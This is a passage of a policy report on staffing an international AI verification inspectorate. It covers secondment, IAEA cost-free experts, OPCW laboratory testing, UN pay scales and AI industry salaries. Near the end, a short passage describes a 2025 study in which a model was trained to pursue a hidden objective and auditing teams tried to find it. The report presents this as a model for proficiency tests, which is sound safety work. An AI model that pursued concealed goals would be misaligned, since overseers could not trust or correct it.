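Direct employment was slower than secondment. UNMOVIC reported that it was ready to start work at the end of August 2000, eight months after the resolution, whereas UNSCOM had needed about two months to put a team in the field. The delay did not matter because Iraq refused entry until November 2002, but it would have mattered a great deal in 1991.

The new commission also lost experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete with all other applicants for UN posts. The staffing rules were only part of the reason, as there had been no inspections for over a year. But an inspectorate with its own permanent staff could have kept its specialists on the payroll, whereas UNSCOM's specialists had home employers who wanted them back.

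UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in less than four months and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. The American-led search after the 2003 invasion also found no stockpiles. Staff on UN contracts were evidently competent enough to reach the correct conclusion. Their task differed from that of their predecessors at UNSCOM, who had faced an active effort to conceal real weapons and had still uncovered a biological programme. UN contracts would not have kept hidden listening equipment out of UNSCOM's baggage. Preventing this required technical security and a strict rule on intelligence, which UNMOVIC adopted along with its new contracts.

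### Do secondees stay loyal to home?

Most systematic research on secondees' loyalty is about the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law. Jean Monnet, who led its forerunner from 1952, wanted a small body of top experts on loan from governments, according to *The Compound machinery of government*. Secondees never dominated the Commission, though their number grew in the 1990s.

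The political scientists Jarle Trondal, Zuzana Murdoch and Benny Geys surveyed all 1,098 seconded national experts working at the European Commission between January and April 2011. About 400 replied, according to *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission* (Policy & Politics, 2015). The researchers expected an expert's independence to depend on ties to both employers and on how similar the two workplaces were. *On Trojan Horses*, by the same researchers, concludes that secondees are in practice likely to be fairly independent of their governments.

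How an organisation treats its secondees seems to affect their loyalty. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, found that secondees were more attached to the Commission than their career incentives would suggest, particularly if they felt that it treated them like permanent staff. An inspectorate that kept secondees out of meetings to protect itself might therefore make them more loyal to their home governments. However, the survey cannot show whether better treatment causes attachment, since secondees who already like the Commission may judge its treatment of them more favourably.

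These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported. Nearly two-thirds of the secondees did not reply, and anyone passing information to their government would have had good reason not to. *Supranationalism in question* (Connolly and Kassim, 2016) criticises research on Commission staff more generally for drawing on small or narrow groups. EU governments are also allies with a shared legal system, and a secondee who drafts rules on food labelling is under much less pressure than one who inspects a rival's weapons plant.

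A single breach also does more damage in verification. Suppose that 2% of secondees would pass secrets to their governments. An inspectorate with 50 such secondees would have a 64% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), even though a survey would correctly find the group loyal overall. If the rate among directly employed staff were 0.5%, the chance with 50 of them would be 22%. On these invented figures, direct employment would cut the risk by about two-thirds, but the inspectorate would need to limit access to secrets either way.

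### Making secondment safer

Defenders of secondment can point out that without it, some specialist posts would stay empty. Few people have designed a warhead or a large chip cluster, and many of them will join an international body only if they can return to their old job. Secondees also bring current knowledge and take home an understanding of how inspections work. Tenure limits strengthen the case for secondment, because an OPCW inspector on an ordinary contract may also be counting on the home government for the next job. The gap in independence between secondees and non-career staff is therefore narrower than the one Hammarskjöld described, because he compared secondees with officials who had jobs for life.

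Critics reply that even an honest secondee can damage an inspection, because a government accused of cheating can cast doubt on the findings by showing that its rival pays one of the inspectors. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, also objects that inspectors whom states lend for each crisis have uneven training and no experience of working as a team, which leads to delays, clumsiness and suspicion of bias. Training before deployment can fix much of the practical problem, as it did for UNMOVIC's roster. Suspicion of bias, which is greatest when the findings matter most, is harder to remove.

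An organisation can narrow the difference on each of the three tests. Donors could pay into a common fund, from which the organisation would pay secondees its normal salaries in place of a government wage. The loan agreement could guarantee secondees their old grade on return, whatever the inspections found, and set one non-renewable term so that a government has no extension to refuse. Following Canada's argument, it could also let secondees compete for ordinary posts without their government's consent. A government could still punish a secondee with a dull posting, which an outsider would find hard to prove.

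Some measures do not depend on the government's good faith. The organisation can keep secondees off inspections of their own country and its close rivals, log which files they open, and publish which government lent each of them. In a 2003 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked for reports every two years giving the nationality, department, length of service and duties of gratis personnel. Borrowing staff from another international body avoids most of the problem, because a government then does not control the job the secondee will return to. UN organisations already lend each other staff, normally for up to two years.

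Caps on numbers need more care. In 1986, in response to the Soviet practice, a UN expert group recommended that no more than half of any country's nationals should be on fixed-term contracts. That rule would make no sense in an organisation that gives everyone a fixed term. Under Hammarskjöld's cap of one-third of all staff, an AI inspectorate with 25 technical specialists among its 100 professionals could borrow all 25 from governments. Applying the same fraction to the specialists alone would limit it to eight, and it would have to hire the other 17 itself. If no country could lend more than two specialists, borrowing eight would require at least four governments.

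## Experts lent by national laboratories

Some of the specialists a verification body needs work almost only for governments. When South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, the IAEA had to judge whether the remaining parts and records matched that account. It brought in weapons designers from nuclear-armed states because it could not have trained its own recruits for the job. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its nuclear-armed members from helping other countries to make nuclear weapons, and secrecy laws keep warhead designs inside a few state laboratories.

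Trace analysis is rare mainly because it is expensive and has few other customers. An inspector wipes a cloth over surfaces in a nuclear plant, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The particles' composition can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its government declared. The IAEA has its own laboratory near Vienna but also relies on a network of national ones. GAO lists seven American members, six run by the Department of Energy and one by the Air Force. The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

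The IAEA's members also preferred to do safeguards research themselves rather than pay the agency to do it, so in 1977 the United States set up the first member-state support programme for safeguards. According to Stern and Pepper (2013), two staff members at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the United States expected an initial $2.6 million to meet all the needs of the agency's safeguards department. By 2013 the programme had spent more than $300 million on over 1,200 tasks.

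### From request to posting

In 2022 the IAEA had 410 support tasks under way with 22 programmes. The United States had accepted 105 of them, the European Commission 35, France 29 and China three. Many tasks produce an instrument or a training course. Germany, for example, trains IAEA inspectors to work at enrichment plants.

When the IAEA's safeguards department needs an expert, it writes a job description and a rough cost estimate, and the agency sends both to governments that might pay. Under the procedure in the IAEA's guide for donors, *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), an interested government then proposes at least three qualified candidates, and the agency interviews those who meet its requirements and chooses one. The government pledges the money in writing and transfers it. The IAEA makes a job offer only after the money arrives.

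In the United States, an interagency committee called the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support (SSTS) decides which requests to accept. The energy, state and defence departments and the nuclear regulator each have one vote. SSTS's *U.S. Support to IAEA Safeguards* (2017) requires every task to be consistent with the government's own goals. A project office at Brookhaven then advertises the post and asks contacts at the national laboratories and in industry for nominations. SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017) normally limits these posts to US citizens and says that recruitment can take a long time.

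Most American experts sign an IAEA contract, and the agency pays their salaries with the donor's money. They are subject to the staff rules, including the ban on taking instructions from governments. A donor may instead pay an expert directly, but the IAEA can require a staff contract for anyone in the safeguards department who needs to see confidential inspection data.

Under the American rules, a first posting lasts two years, and an extension requires a continuing need, good performance and the donor's consent. The IAEA allows up to seven years in total, but the United States normally limits experts to five years and junior professional officers to two. The American committee prefers to lend people for new fields or one-off projects and expects the agency to hire its own staff for routine work. For instance, three American engineers helped the IAEA set up remote monitoring, which lets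 staff in Vienna read data from cameras and electronic seals at distant plants.

During the posting, the IAEA sends the Brookhaven office a work plan and quarterly progress reports. A donor government can reasonably ask what its money has bought, but the reports also give it a regular view of work inside the safeguards department that other governments may not get.

In 2022 donors' cash paid for only 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior officers across the safeguards programme, according to GAO. The United States lent 188 experts and 25 junior officers between 1977 and 2013, for an average of just over three years each. The technical assistance programme in the table pays their salaries and also funds equipment and laboratory work.

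| US voluntary support for IAEA safeguards, 2022 | Cash ($ million) | In kind ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance programme | 13.5 | 4.6 | 18.1 |
| Urgent projects | 1.35 | 4.0 | 5.35 |
| Analysis of environmental samples | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Work in Ukraine and at US sites | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Total | 17.6 | 13.1 | 30.7 |

The energy department's nuclear security agency spent another $103 million on its own related work, such as research at the laboratories and training for other countries. That money helps keep safeguards specialists employed at the laboratories, where the Brookhaven office looks for some of its candidates. An AI inspectorate that hoped to borrow specialists would probably also need governments to pay for a larger group of them at home.

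### Who may inspect

The IAEA pays for inspectors and inspections from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, and not from voluntary contributions. Agency officials told GAO that voluntary money is not guaranteed and so cannot support the agency's core work. The policy also prevents a rich government from paying for extra inspectors and expecting some say over where they go.

Lent experts may accompany an inspection, but under the American rules they may not act as inspectors, supervise staff or sign for the agency. The IAEA's guide also bars lent experts on staff contracts from representing the agency or making policy.

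The policy ties the number of inspectors to a budget that members have mostly allowed to rise only with inflation since the 1980s, and sometimes by less. For 2023 the IAEA calculated that it needed a 9.9% increase to preserve its purchasing power, but members approved 4.9%. Japan is building a fuel plant at Rokkasho where the IAEA expects to keep three inspectors at all times. To cover that rota the agency will need eight or nine more people, about a tenth of the division responsible for the region, and Japan could not simply offer to pay their salaries.

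The line between inspection and support is less clear in practice. In 2022 lent staff worked on fuel-cycle analysis, training and data evaluation. An analyst who decides that a sample looks suspicious may affect the IAEA's conclusion more than the inspector who collected the sample. The policy ensures that a regular staff member takes formal responsibility for a finding, but that person may depend heavily on a lent expert to understand it.

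Officials from some member countries told GAO that voluntary support arouses suspicion and resentment among governments without programmes of their own, which see little of what it pays for. American officials replied that those governments could start programmes or ask the secretariat for details. Many poorer countries cannot realistically start a programme. The agency could more easily publish regular lists of lent experts, like those the UN General Assembly requested in 2003.

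Events in 2026 have weakened the argument that the regular budget is dependable. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the United States and China together owe about 45% of it and have increasingly paid late. In June the IAEA's head warned that without large payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. In October *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) said that the United States had reportedly limited funding for two leading nonproliferation bodies. Voluntary money would be no safer, since the United States is also the largest voluntary donor to safeguards. A new inspectorate would need a reserve large enough to pay its inspectors through a year of late dues.

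### The shortage of 2005

GAO warned in October 2005 that the IAEA faced a "looming human capital crisis". Thirty-eight of the agency's 75 senior inspectors and top safeguards managers were due to retire within five years, including several inspectors specialising in uranium enrichment. Fewer than one in ten applicants for inspector posts in 2004 were well qualified, and new recruits needed a year or two to become fully capable.

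The IAEA's own rules made the shortage worse. In 2003 it asked the United States for an expert in environmental samples, then refused to appoint the man because he was 62, the agency's retirement age. The United States hired him as a part-time consultant to the agency, at a higher cost. The IAEA also took more than two years to fill a senior technician's post at its laboratory.

The agency has since relaxed its age limits. Under the 2019 guide, it accepts lent experts on staff contracts up to the age of 63 and most others up to 69. When GAO reviewed safeguards again in 2024, it named five broad pressures on them, including tight budgets and new types of reactor, but did not name a wave of retirements. The agency evidently kept operating through the departures, though neither audit measured how much expertise it lost.

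The United States meanwhile tried to bring younger people into the field. It approved 35 junior officer posts in the IAEA's safeguards department between 2005 and mid-2015, according to *Career Progression of Junior Professional Officers* (Pepper, Carbonaro and colleagues, 2015). Afterwards these officers were most likely to work for the IAEA, another international organisation or an American national laboratory. Brookhaven also ran a three-week course to attract Americans to safeguards work.

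### Coming home

Ten years after GAO's warning, Americans returning from Vienna faced a different problem, a lack of safeguards work. The energy department asked Brookhaven to find out how they fared. *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization* (Gallucci and Poe, 2015) began with eleven telephone interviews with former junior officers, cost-free experts and regular staff. Most had moved home smoothly, and none had looked for work outside safeguards. But several said they now spent 80 to 90% of their time on other projects, even though their employers had hired them for their safeguards experience.

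The researchers had not expected that complaint, so they followed it up with a web survey of 35 returnees. Twenty replied, of whom eight were former regular staff, six former experts and six former junior officers. Eighteen of the 20 thought they had come home with valuable skills. Eleven spent a day a week or less on safeguards, including five who spent no time on them, and 13 wanted to do more.

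Gallucci and Poe report that a slight majority felt their employer did not recognise, value or make good use of their expertise, but the survey data are more evenly balanced. The 20 respondents could tick both yes and no, and they gave 11 yeses and 12 noes. Three must therefore have ticked both, leaving eight who answered only yes and nine who answered only no.

Respondents mostly blamed a lack of money. National laboratories recruited returnees readily, but many staff there had to find paying projects to cover their own salaries, and competition for safeguards funding was fierce. One former inspector, by then managing budgets, thought some colleagues assumed inspectors only filled in forms. Another respondent had searched for an American safeguards job for two years without finding one. A software specialist found that Silicon Valley employers saw time at the IAEA as an exotic curiosity.

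With only 20 replies from one country, the survey cannot show how common these problems are, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, Brookhaven helps run the American programme and had little reason to exaggerate its failings. The findings suggest that a guaranteed job at home is not enough to make a posting attractive. An AI inspectorate could ask each lending laboratory to set aside a year or two of funded verification work for every expert who returns. This would also keep the expert available for another mission.

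### Sending out the work

A secretariat can also send the work to the specialists. If the OPCW needs chemical samples analysed off-site, the Convention requires it to use at least two designated laboratories. These are mostly government or university laboratories that have passed the organisation's proficiency tests. There are more than twenty, spread across several regions.

For each test, the OPCW sends laboratories samples containing small amounts of chemicals, which they must identify within 15 days. To remain designated, a laboratory must have earned at least two A grades and one B in its last three tests. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not in the sample fails the test.

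The OPCW also checks laboratories during real investigations by sending them control samples along with the genuine ones. In 2018 its inspectors took samples in Salisbury, England, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of a nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different compound, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had detected an ingredient of BZ that the OPCW had put in a control sample.

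Using two laboratories reduces the risk that one specialist's mistake or loyalty to a government will decide the result. If each missed a banned chemical 5% of the time, independently of the other, both would miss it once in 400 cases. However, laboratories that use the same methods may miss the same things, so the real risk of both missing it is probably higher.

A lent expert is more useful than an outside laboratory when the work requires asking questions, improvising or visiting the site. Lent experts can also teach the permanent staff. A secretariat that sends out all its analysis may lose the ability to judge the results. Developing new tools outside the agency can also be slow. In 2007 the IAEA proposed an automatic system for checking uranium cylinders, and an American laboratory delivered the prototype in February 2022. AI hardware would change several times over such a period.

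### Laboratories that could check AI

Government AI institutes are the most obvious source of people to test finished models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested leading models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France have public bodies doing related work, and their staff might be acceptable at both American and Chinese sites. But these institutes have relied largely on companies' agreement for access. They also do not train the most advanced models, so staff who test models well may have little idea what the records of a very large training run should look like.

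Staff at the US energy department's laboratories know more about large computers. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore run some of the world's most powerful scientific computers, so their engineers have experience connecting tens of thousands of processors and tracing faults among them. They are also used to handling secrets, and several laboratories already support the IAEA. In 2025 the department's nuclear security agency worked with the AI company Anthropic on a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, which required knowledge the company could not lawfully have. But China might well object to inspectors from laboratories that design American warheads, and the United States would probably have similar doubts about their Chinese counterparts.

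Chip-security laboratories could test whether seals and monitoring devices resist tampering. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, such laboratories already test the chips in bank cards and passports by attacking them, for example by measuring their power use or disturbing them with a laser. National authorities oversee this testing, so an inspectorate could build on existing licences. But an AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, too many to examine one by one, so a laboratory would have to compare selected parts with the manufacturer's confidential designs.

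All these institutions are at a disadvantage compared with nuclear laboratories, because private companies develop the most advanced AI models and design the chips, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and kept the knowledge. Oak Ridge's Frontier computer, which started up in 2022, has about 38,000 graphics processors. Two years later the AI company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 newer ones. Laboratory staff can practise on older chips and on models that anyone may download, but they may miss problems that appear only in the newest systems. Lending them to the inspectorate would not alone give them experience with those systems. Governments could narrow the gap by requiring companies to give designated laboratories regular access.

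An inspectorate could send some AI work to outside laboratories, much as the OPCW does with chemical samples. Inspectors could choose chips at random and send them to two laboratories. But a model's developer would not let a copy leave its premises, so the testers would have to go to the developer.

Proficiency tests could still show which testers to trust. The inspectorate could hide a known ability in a practice model and see who finds it. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result suggests that inspectors' access may matter as much as their skill.

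An AI inspectorate that copied the IAEA's policy would also have to decide which of its specialists count as inspectors. If its machine-learning engineers count as support staff, laboratories can lend them at their governments' expense, but inspectors with less technical knowledge will sign findings they cannot fully check. If the engineers count as inspectors, the organisation has to pay them from its regular budget, on an international salary scale.

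## International pay scales and AI industry salaries

The IAEA and the CTBTO belong to the common system, the pay rules shared by the UN and most of its agencies. The OPCW is not a UN agency but also uses the UN salary scales. An AI inspectorate would probably start from the same scales, because its member governments already fund organisations that use them.

### How the UN sets pay

UN professional salaries are based on the Noblemaire principle, named after the chairman of a League of Nations committee. It holds that an international civil service should be able to recruit from every member state, including the one that pays its own officials best. The UN therefore bases its pay on that of the best-paid national civil service, which it has so far always taken to be the US federal service. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), a 15-member body that regulates pay across the UN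 system, explains the method in *United Nations Common System of Salaries, Allowances and Benefits* (2022).

According to *Base salary scales for Professional and higher categories*, a history from the board of UN agency heads (CEB), the commission looked for other ways to set pay but concluded in 1976 that no alternative to the principle was acceptable. In 1981 it tried to check whether West Germany's civil service paid better than the American one, but it could not compare the pensions or adjust reliably for exchange rates and prices.

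UN staff in New York are meant to earn 10 to 20% more after tax than American officials in similar jobs in Washington, with a target of 15%. The margin compensates for living abroad and for weaker job security and promotion prospects. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) acts when the margin falls below 13% or rises above 17%. For the base scale, ICSC compares the sixth step of grade P-4 with two fairly senior American grades, GS-13 and GS-14. A P-4 engineer's pay therefore follows the pay of Washington officials in general, and any gap between the US government and private employers carries over into the UN scale.

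Each grade has a base salary that is the same everywhere and rises in steps with service. The organisation deducts staff assessment, an internal tax, from the gross salary. The gross salary at the first step of P-4 is $109,324 for 2026. The assessment takes 17% of the first $50,000, 24% of the next $50,000 and 30% of the rest, which leaves the net salary of $86,027 given in ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*. Most countries do not tax this income, but a few, including the United States, tax their own nationals on it, and the organisation reimburses those staff.

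Staff also receive a cost-of-living supplement called post adjustment, a percentage of net base salary that differs by city and moves with prices and exchange rates. ICSC's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026) shows how it protects staff who spend euros. A P-4 official in Paris at step six, with a dependent spouse, took home €10,072 in December 2025 and €10,079 in January 2026, although the dollar value of that pay fell by $75.

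Allowances depend on family and housing. A dependent spouse adds 6% to net pay, and staff can get grants for children's education, home leave and moving. Newcomers can claim a rent subsidy. A single P-4 official in Vienna earning $11,205 a month would be expected to spend 20% of it, or $2,241, on rent. If the rent were $3,000, the organisation would pay 80% of the excess, about $607 a month, for the first four years and a shrinking share of it for the next three.

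### Pay in The Hague, Vienna and Geneva

The table shows annual pay from the first step of each grade to the last, after staff assessment but before allowances and pension contributions. It combines the 2026 base scale with the supplements in *Post adjustment classification memo for February 2026* (Pagan, 2026), which were 50.8% for the Netherlands, 56.3% for Austria and 93.8% for Switzerland.

| Grade | The Hague | Vienna | Geneva |
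|---|---|---|---|
| P-3 | $108,000–139,000 | $111,000–144,000 | $138,000–179,000 |
| P-4 | $130,000–164,000 | $134,000–170,000 | $167,000–210,000 |
| P-5 | $156,000–191,000 | $161,000–198,000 | $200,000–245,000 |

Recruits should expect pay at the lower end of the range. OPCW's *Senior Investigator (P-4)*, a vacancy that closed in July 2026, offered an estimated $10,672 a month, which works out at the first-step salary plus a supplement of about 49%. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February, offered $8,727. The equivalent figures in summer 2023 were $10,020 and $8,228, so advertised pay has risen by about 6% in roughly three years.

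The link to American pay is now holding UN salaries down. By early 2026 New York's cost of living justified a larger supplement than the UN paid, but paying it in full would have pushed the margin above 17%. The commission therefore held the increase back and cut every other city's supplement in proportion. In The Hague the cut costs a new P-4 recruit just under $3,000 a year.

Governments have been pressing for lower UN pay. The General Assembly asked the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) to consider a narrower margin with a lower target, according to *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026) by FICSA, a federation of staff associations. FICSA has an interest in choosing figures that favour its members, but it cites a paper from the commission itself, which found that the US government's combined pay and benefits were more generous than the UN's at 21 of the 25 locations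 examined. FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) reports that in July the commission left the margin unchanged, ordered a study lasting until July 2028 and froze net pay in New York in the meantime. A new AI body would be asking for higher salaries from governments that have recently tried to restrain them.

### What AI companies pay

Technology companies pay their specialists in both salary and shares. The shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over about four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. Reports of industry pay often combine salary with shares, and include a few exceptionally well-paid people alongside ordinary staff.

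The median is the safest guide to ordinary pay, and American companies listed on the stock market have to publish it. Meta's median employee received about $417,000 in 2024, including shares. At Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, the median was about $301,000 for the financial year ending in January 2025. Both figures cover the whole workforce, from recruiters to directors, so experienced chip designers and machine-learning researchers probably earn much more.

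Job advertisements list salary but not shares, which can be worth far more. In 2025 Anthropic typically advertised salaries of roughly $300,000 to $400,000 for security engineers and $300,000 to $550,000 for researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, though a few very large grants can raise the average far above what most staff get.

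The largest offers are a poor guide to the market an inspectorate would recruit from. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. No public body could match that, and one following OPCW rules would have struggled to hire him at any salary. A P-3 inspector needs at least five years' relevant experience with an advanced degree, or seven with a first degree. The P-4 Senior Investigator vacancy requires seven years even with an advanced degree. If an AI inspectorate copied these thresholds, some of the most capable people in a young field would qualify only for P-2, which starts at about $85,000 in The Hague.

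Before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, its staff could turn shares into cash only when the company arranged a sale. Now they can sell vested shares on the market whenever they like, once any initial restrictions on selling have ended. Someone who has done so may be able to afford several years on a public salary. But staff with unvested shares can now see from the daily share price how much they would lose by resigning. An inspectorate recruiting from a newly listed company is therefore likely to have the best prospects with long-serving staff whose early grants have already vested, though whether they could keep those shares as inspectors is a separate question.

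### Three years at P-4

A hypothetical mid-career researcher in San Francisco might have a salary of $350,000 and $1.2 million in unvested shares that vest evenly over the next three years. After federal and California taxes, the salary comes to about $215,000 a year. If tax takes half the value of the shares, they add $200,000 a year.

In The Hague, the researcher would start on the first step of P-4 and move up a step each year, earning about $398,000 over three years. That would buy about as much as $474,000 in San Francisco, where prices are higher, based on the UN's supplements for the two cities. The last row of the table adjusts for this difference.

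| Over three years, after tax | Salary only | Salary and unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Company pay | $645,000 | $1,245,000 |
| P-4 pay in The Hague | $398,000 | $398,000 |
| Loss from moving | $247,000 | $847,000 |
| Loss, allowing for lower prices in The Hague | $171,000 | $771,000 |

The shares account for most of the loss and nearly all of the uncertainty. If the share price doubled, the loss before the price adjustment would rise to about $1.45 million, and if it halved, the loss would fall to about $550,000. The calculation leaves out the rent subsidy and other allowances, which would help a researcher with children most. It also leaves out pensions. People who leave the UN pension fund within five years normally get back only their own contributions with interest.

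If the inspectorate hired 50 such people, their ordinary pay would total about $6.6 million a year. The next table shows the extra cost of closing part or all of the gap, before any adjustment for prices.

| Part of the gap closed | Extra cost per year, salary only | Extra cost per year, salary and shares |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $1.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Half | $2.1 million | $7.1 million |
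| All | $4.1 million | $14.1 million |

Closing the whole gap would roughly triple these specialists' pay, and it would cost more for Americans because the body would have to reimburse US tax on the extra pay. Even so, $14.1 million is less than a tenth of what the IAEA allocated to safeguards in 2022, so governments that badly wanted an AI agreement verified could afford it.

Paying only some staff more may leave the others dissatisfied. If the inspectorate had 200 professionals and raised pay to AI industry levels for only 50 of them, a team leader with fifteen years of inspection experience could earn a third as much as an engineer on the same team. Closing the pay gap for those 50 would cost $14.1 million, the same as closing a quarter of it for all 200.

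### Legal ways to pay more

The most direct answer would be a special occupational rate, which pays people in a scarce profession more than others on the same grade. *Compensation Flexibilities*, a guide from the US government's personnel office (OPM), lists special rates for information technology staff in the American civil service, along with recruitment incentives. The UN's pay commission had its secretariat study the American special rates in 1985, but the UN's published scale still has a single set of rates for each grade, whatever the occupation. An AI body could argue that pegging pay to the American civil service should include copying its higher rates for technical staff. Other employees would object that a difficult inspection needs its lawyer and team leader as much as its engineer, and they could take an equal-pay claim to an administrative tribunal.

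The common system allows one narrower payment, a recruitment incentive for experts in highly specialised fields, which the General Assembly approved in 2015. Organisations may pay it if they cannot otherwise attract suitable people. It is capped at 25% of net base salary for each year of the contract, or about $21,500 a year for a new P-4 recruit. This would close about a quarter of the example researcher's salary gap, but less than a tenth of the gap when shares are included.

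The ICSC found that by 2022 only three organisations had paid the incentive. WIPO, the UN's patent and trademark agency, gave $17,500 to a P-4 software developer in Geneva, and UNICEF gave $15,000 to a partnerships specialist in Washington. The UN Development Programme made the third payment. Personnel managers replied that few payments should be expected from a tool meant for rare cases, and that many organisations had to change their rules before they could use it. Both points are fair, but three payments in about six years show that the incentive has had almost no effect on technical recruitment.

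Staff federations also disliked the principle. One feared that candidates would use the incentive to bargain, which men tend to do more successfully. Another saw a risk of favouritism and doubted that a worldwide advertisement could fail to find anyone willing to work in Geneva. A third warned that richer agencies would gain an advantage over poorer ones. A member of the commission pointed out that the two recipients in its latest survey were British and American. This concern about nationality would be stronger for an AI inspectorate, because so many of its highest-paid experts would come from a few countries.

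One of the federations suggested raising job levels instead. Hiring the researcher at P-5 would add about $26,000 a year in The Hague. Together with the maximum incentive, this would close over 60% of the salary gap, but less than a fifth of the gap when shares are included. It would require no change to the UN scale, but UN grades are supposed to reflect a job's duties under a common points system. If machine-learning engineers who manage nobody entered at P-5, other specialists would soon ask for regrading.

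A new body could also stay outside the common system. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do, although they are UN specialised agencies, and FICSA reports that the World Bank and the OECD pay considerably more than the UN. The founding agreement of an AI inspectorate could let its members adopt their own pay scale. But governments created the common system partly to stop international organisations from bidding against one another for staff. An AI body with its own scale would probably recruit some of its security officers and team leaders from the IAEA and the OPCW, leaving fewer for nuclear and chemical inspections. An inspectorate would also have to ask its members to cover its costs, whereas the World Bank can cover its own from lending.

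Consultancy contracts are not bound by the pay scale. The CTBTO allows a consultant 130 working days in total, which would bring in $390,000 at $3,000 a day, although consultants usually owe income tax on their fees. These contracts suit a short task such as designing a test for tampered chips, but they are a poor way to employ inspectors, who need continuous access to confidential files and should not be looking for their next client among the companies they inspect. They also provoke the same complaint about equal pay when a consultant and a staff member do similar work.

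Home governments could top up salaries, as some already do for people they lend. The size of the AI pay gap makes this riskier than usual. If a government covered half the gap in the example, counting shares, it would pay the researcher about $141,000 a year, slightly more than the inspectorate would. Only rich governments could afford to do this for many people. Paying through a common fund would reduce any one donor's influence, but it would not make pay more equal.

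Fees from AI developers would be the easiest source of money. Split among ten large companies, the full $14.1 million would cost each about $1.4 million a year, far less than they pay a handful of senior researchers. A fee-funded body would also need permission to spend the money on higher salaries. WIPO gets most of its income from patent applicants' fees but still pays on the UN scale. The main objection is that the inspectorate's income would depend on the companies it inspects. If it charged by the training run, a finding that stopped a run would also cut its own revenue. Governments could avoid this by collecting a fixed levy and passing it on regardless of what the inspectors found.

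### How far pay decides who comes

Higher pay attracts better candidates to public jobs, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Mexico. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a government recruitment drive that randomly offered 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher test scores and higher earnings elsewhere, and a larger share of those offered a job accepted it. The study found no sign that the higher wage attracted people who cared less about public service. This is evidence against the worry that high pay would fill an inspectorate with people who care mainly about money, although the posts were in local development and paid a tiny fraction of an AI salary.

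International organisations report similar pressure in technical jobs. In the 2022 review of recruitment incentives, the UN's civil aviation agency told the commission that more candidates were declining its offers and more staff were leaving, with particular difficulty in information technology. It said it could always fill its posts, but might not find people of the right quality. The IAEA's 142 applications per professional vacancy are weak evidence that its pay is high enough, because they do not show how many of the best specialists never applied.

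Higher pay would leave other obstacles in place. Both OPCW vacancies from 2026 offer only a two-year contract with six months' probation, and the seven-year limit also applies. Americans who returned from the IAEA complained mostly that there was too little safeguards work at home. A post can also stay empty at any plausible salary if the pool of candidates is small. In August 2026 the OPCW was advertising for a health and safety specialist for the second time, under the title *Inspector (Advanced Health and Safety Specialist) (P-3) Rehire (Re-advertised)*. If only former inspectors could apply, as in the OPCW's earlier rehiring notices, a raise would have added few candidates.

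Many scientists accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them pursue and publish their own research offered markedly less money. Comparing offers to the same person matters because abler scientists tend to get both more freedom and more pay, which can hide the trade-off. An inspectorate can offer unusual work with a public purpose, but it would have to keep most of what its experts learn secret. A researcher who joined for three years might leave with no publications to show a future employer. Letting inspectors publish new testing methods, with the companies' confidential details removed, would cost very little and might persuade some people to join who would not do so for another $20,000.

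## How national AI institutes have recruited and kept technical staff

Since 2023, several national AI institutes have hired AI specialists who could earn far more in industry. They are the closest existing test of whether an international inspectorate could do the same. Most of them test models and have no enforcement powers, so they are a better guide to recruiting model testers than inspectors who would count chips.

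### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government launched the AI Security Institute in November 2023. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Two months later The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its whole workforce at about 100. That figure is probably too low, because the institute also employs policy and operations staff. Its recruits have come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies.

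Technical staff receive a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance, which they can spend as they like. The table shows the five levels in the AI Security Institute's vacancy for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Allowance as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 | 63–88% |
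| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 | 79–101% |
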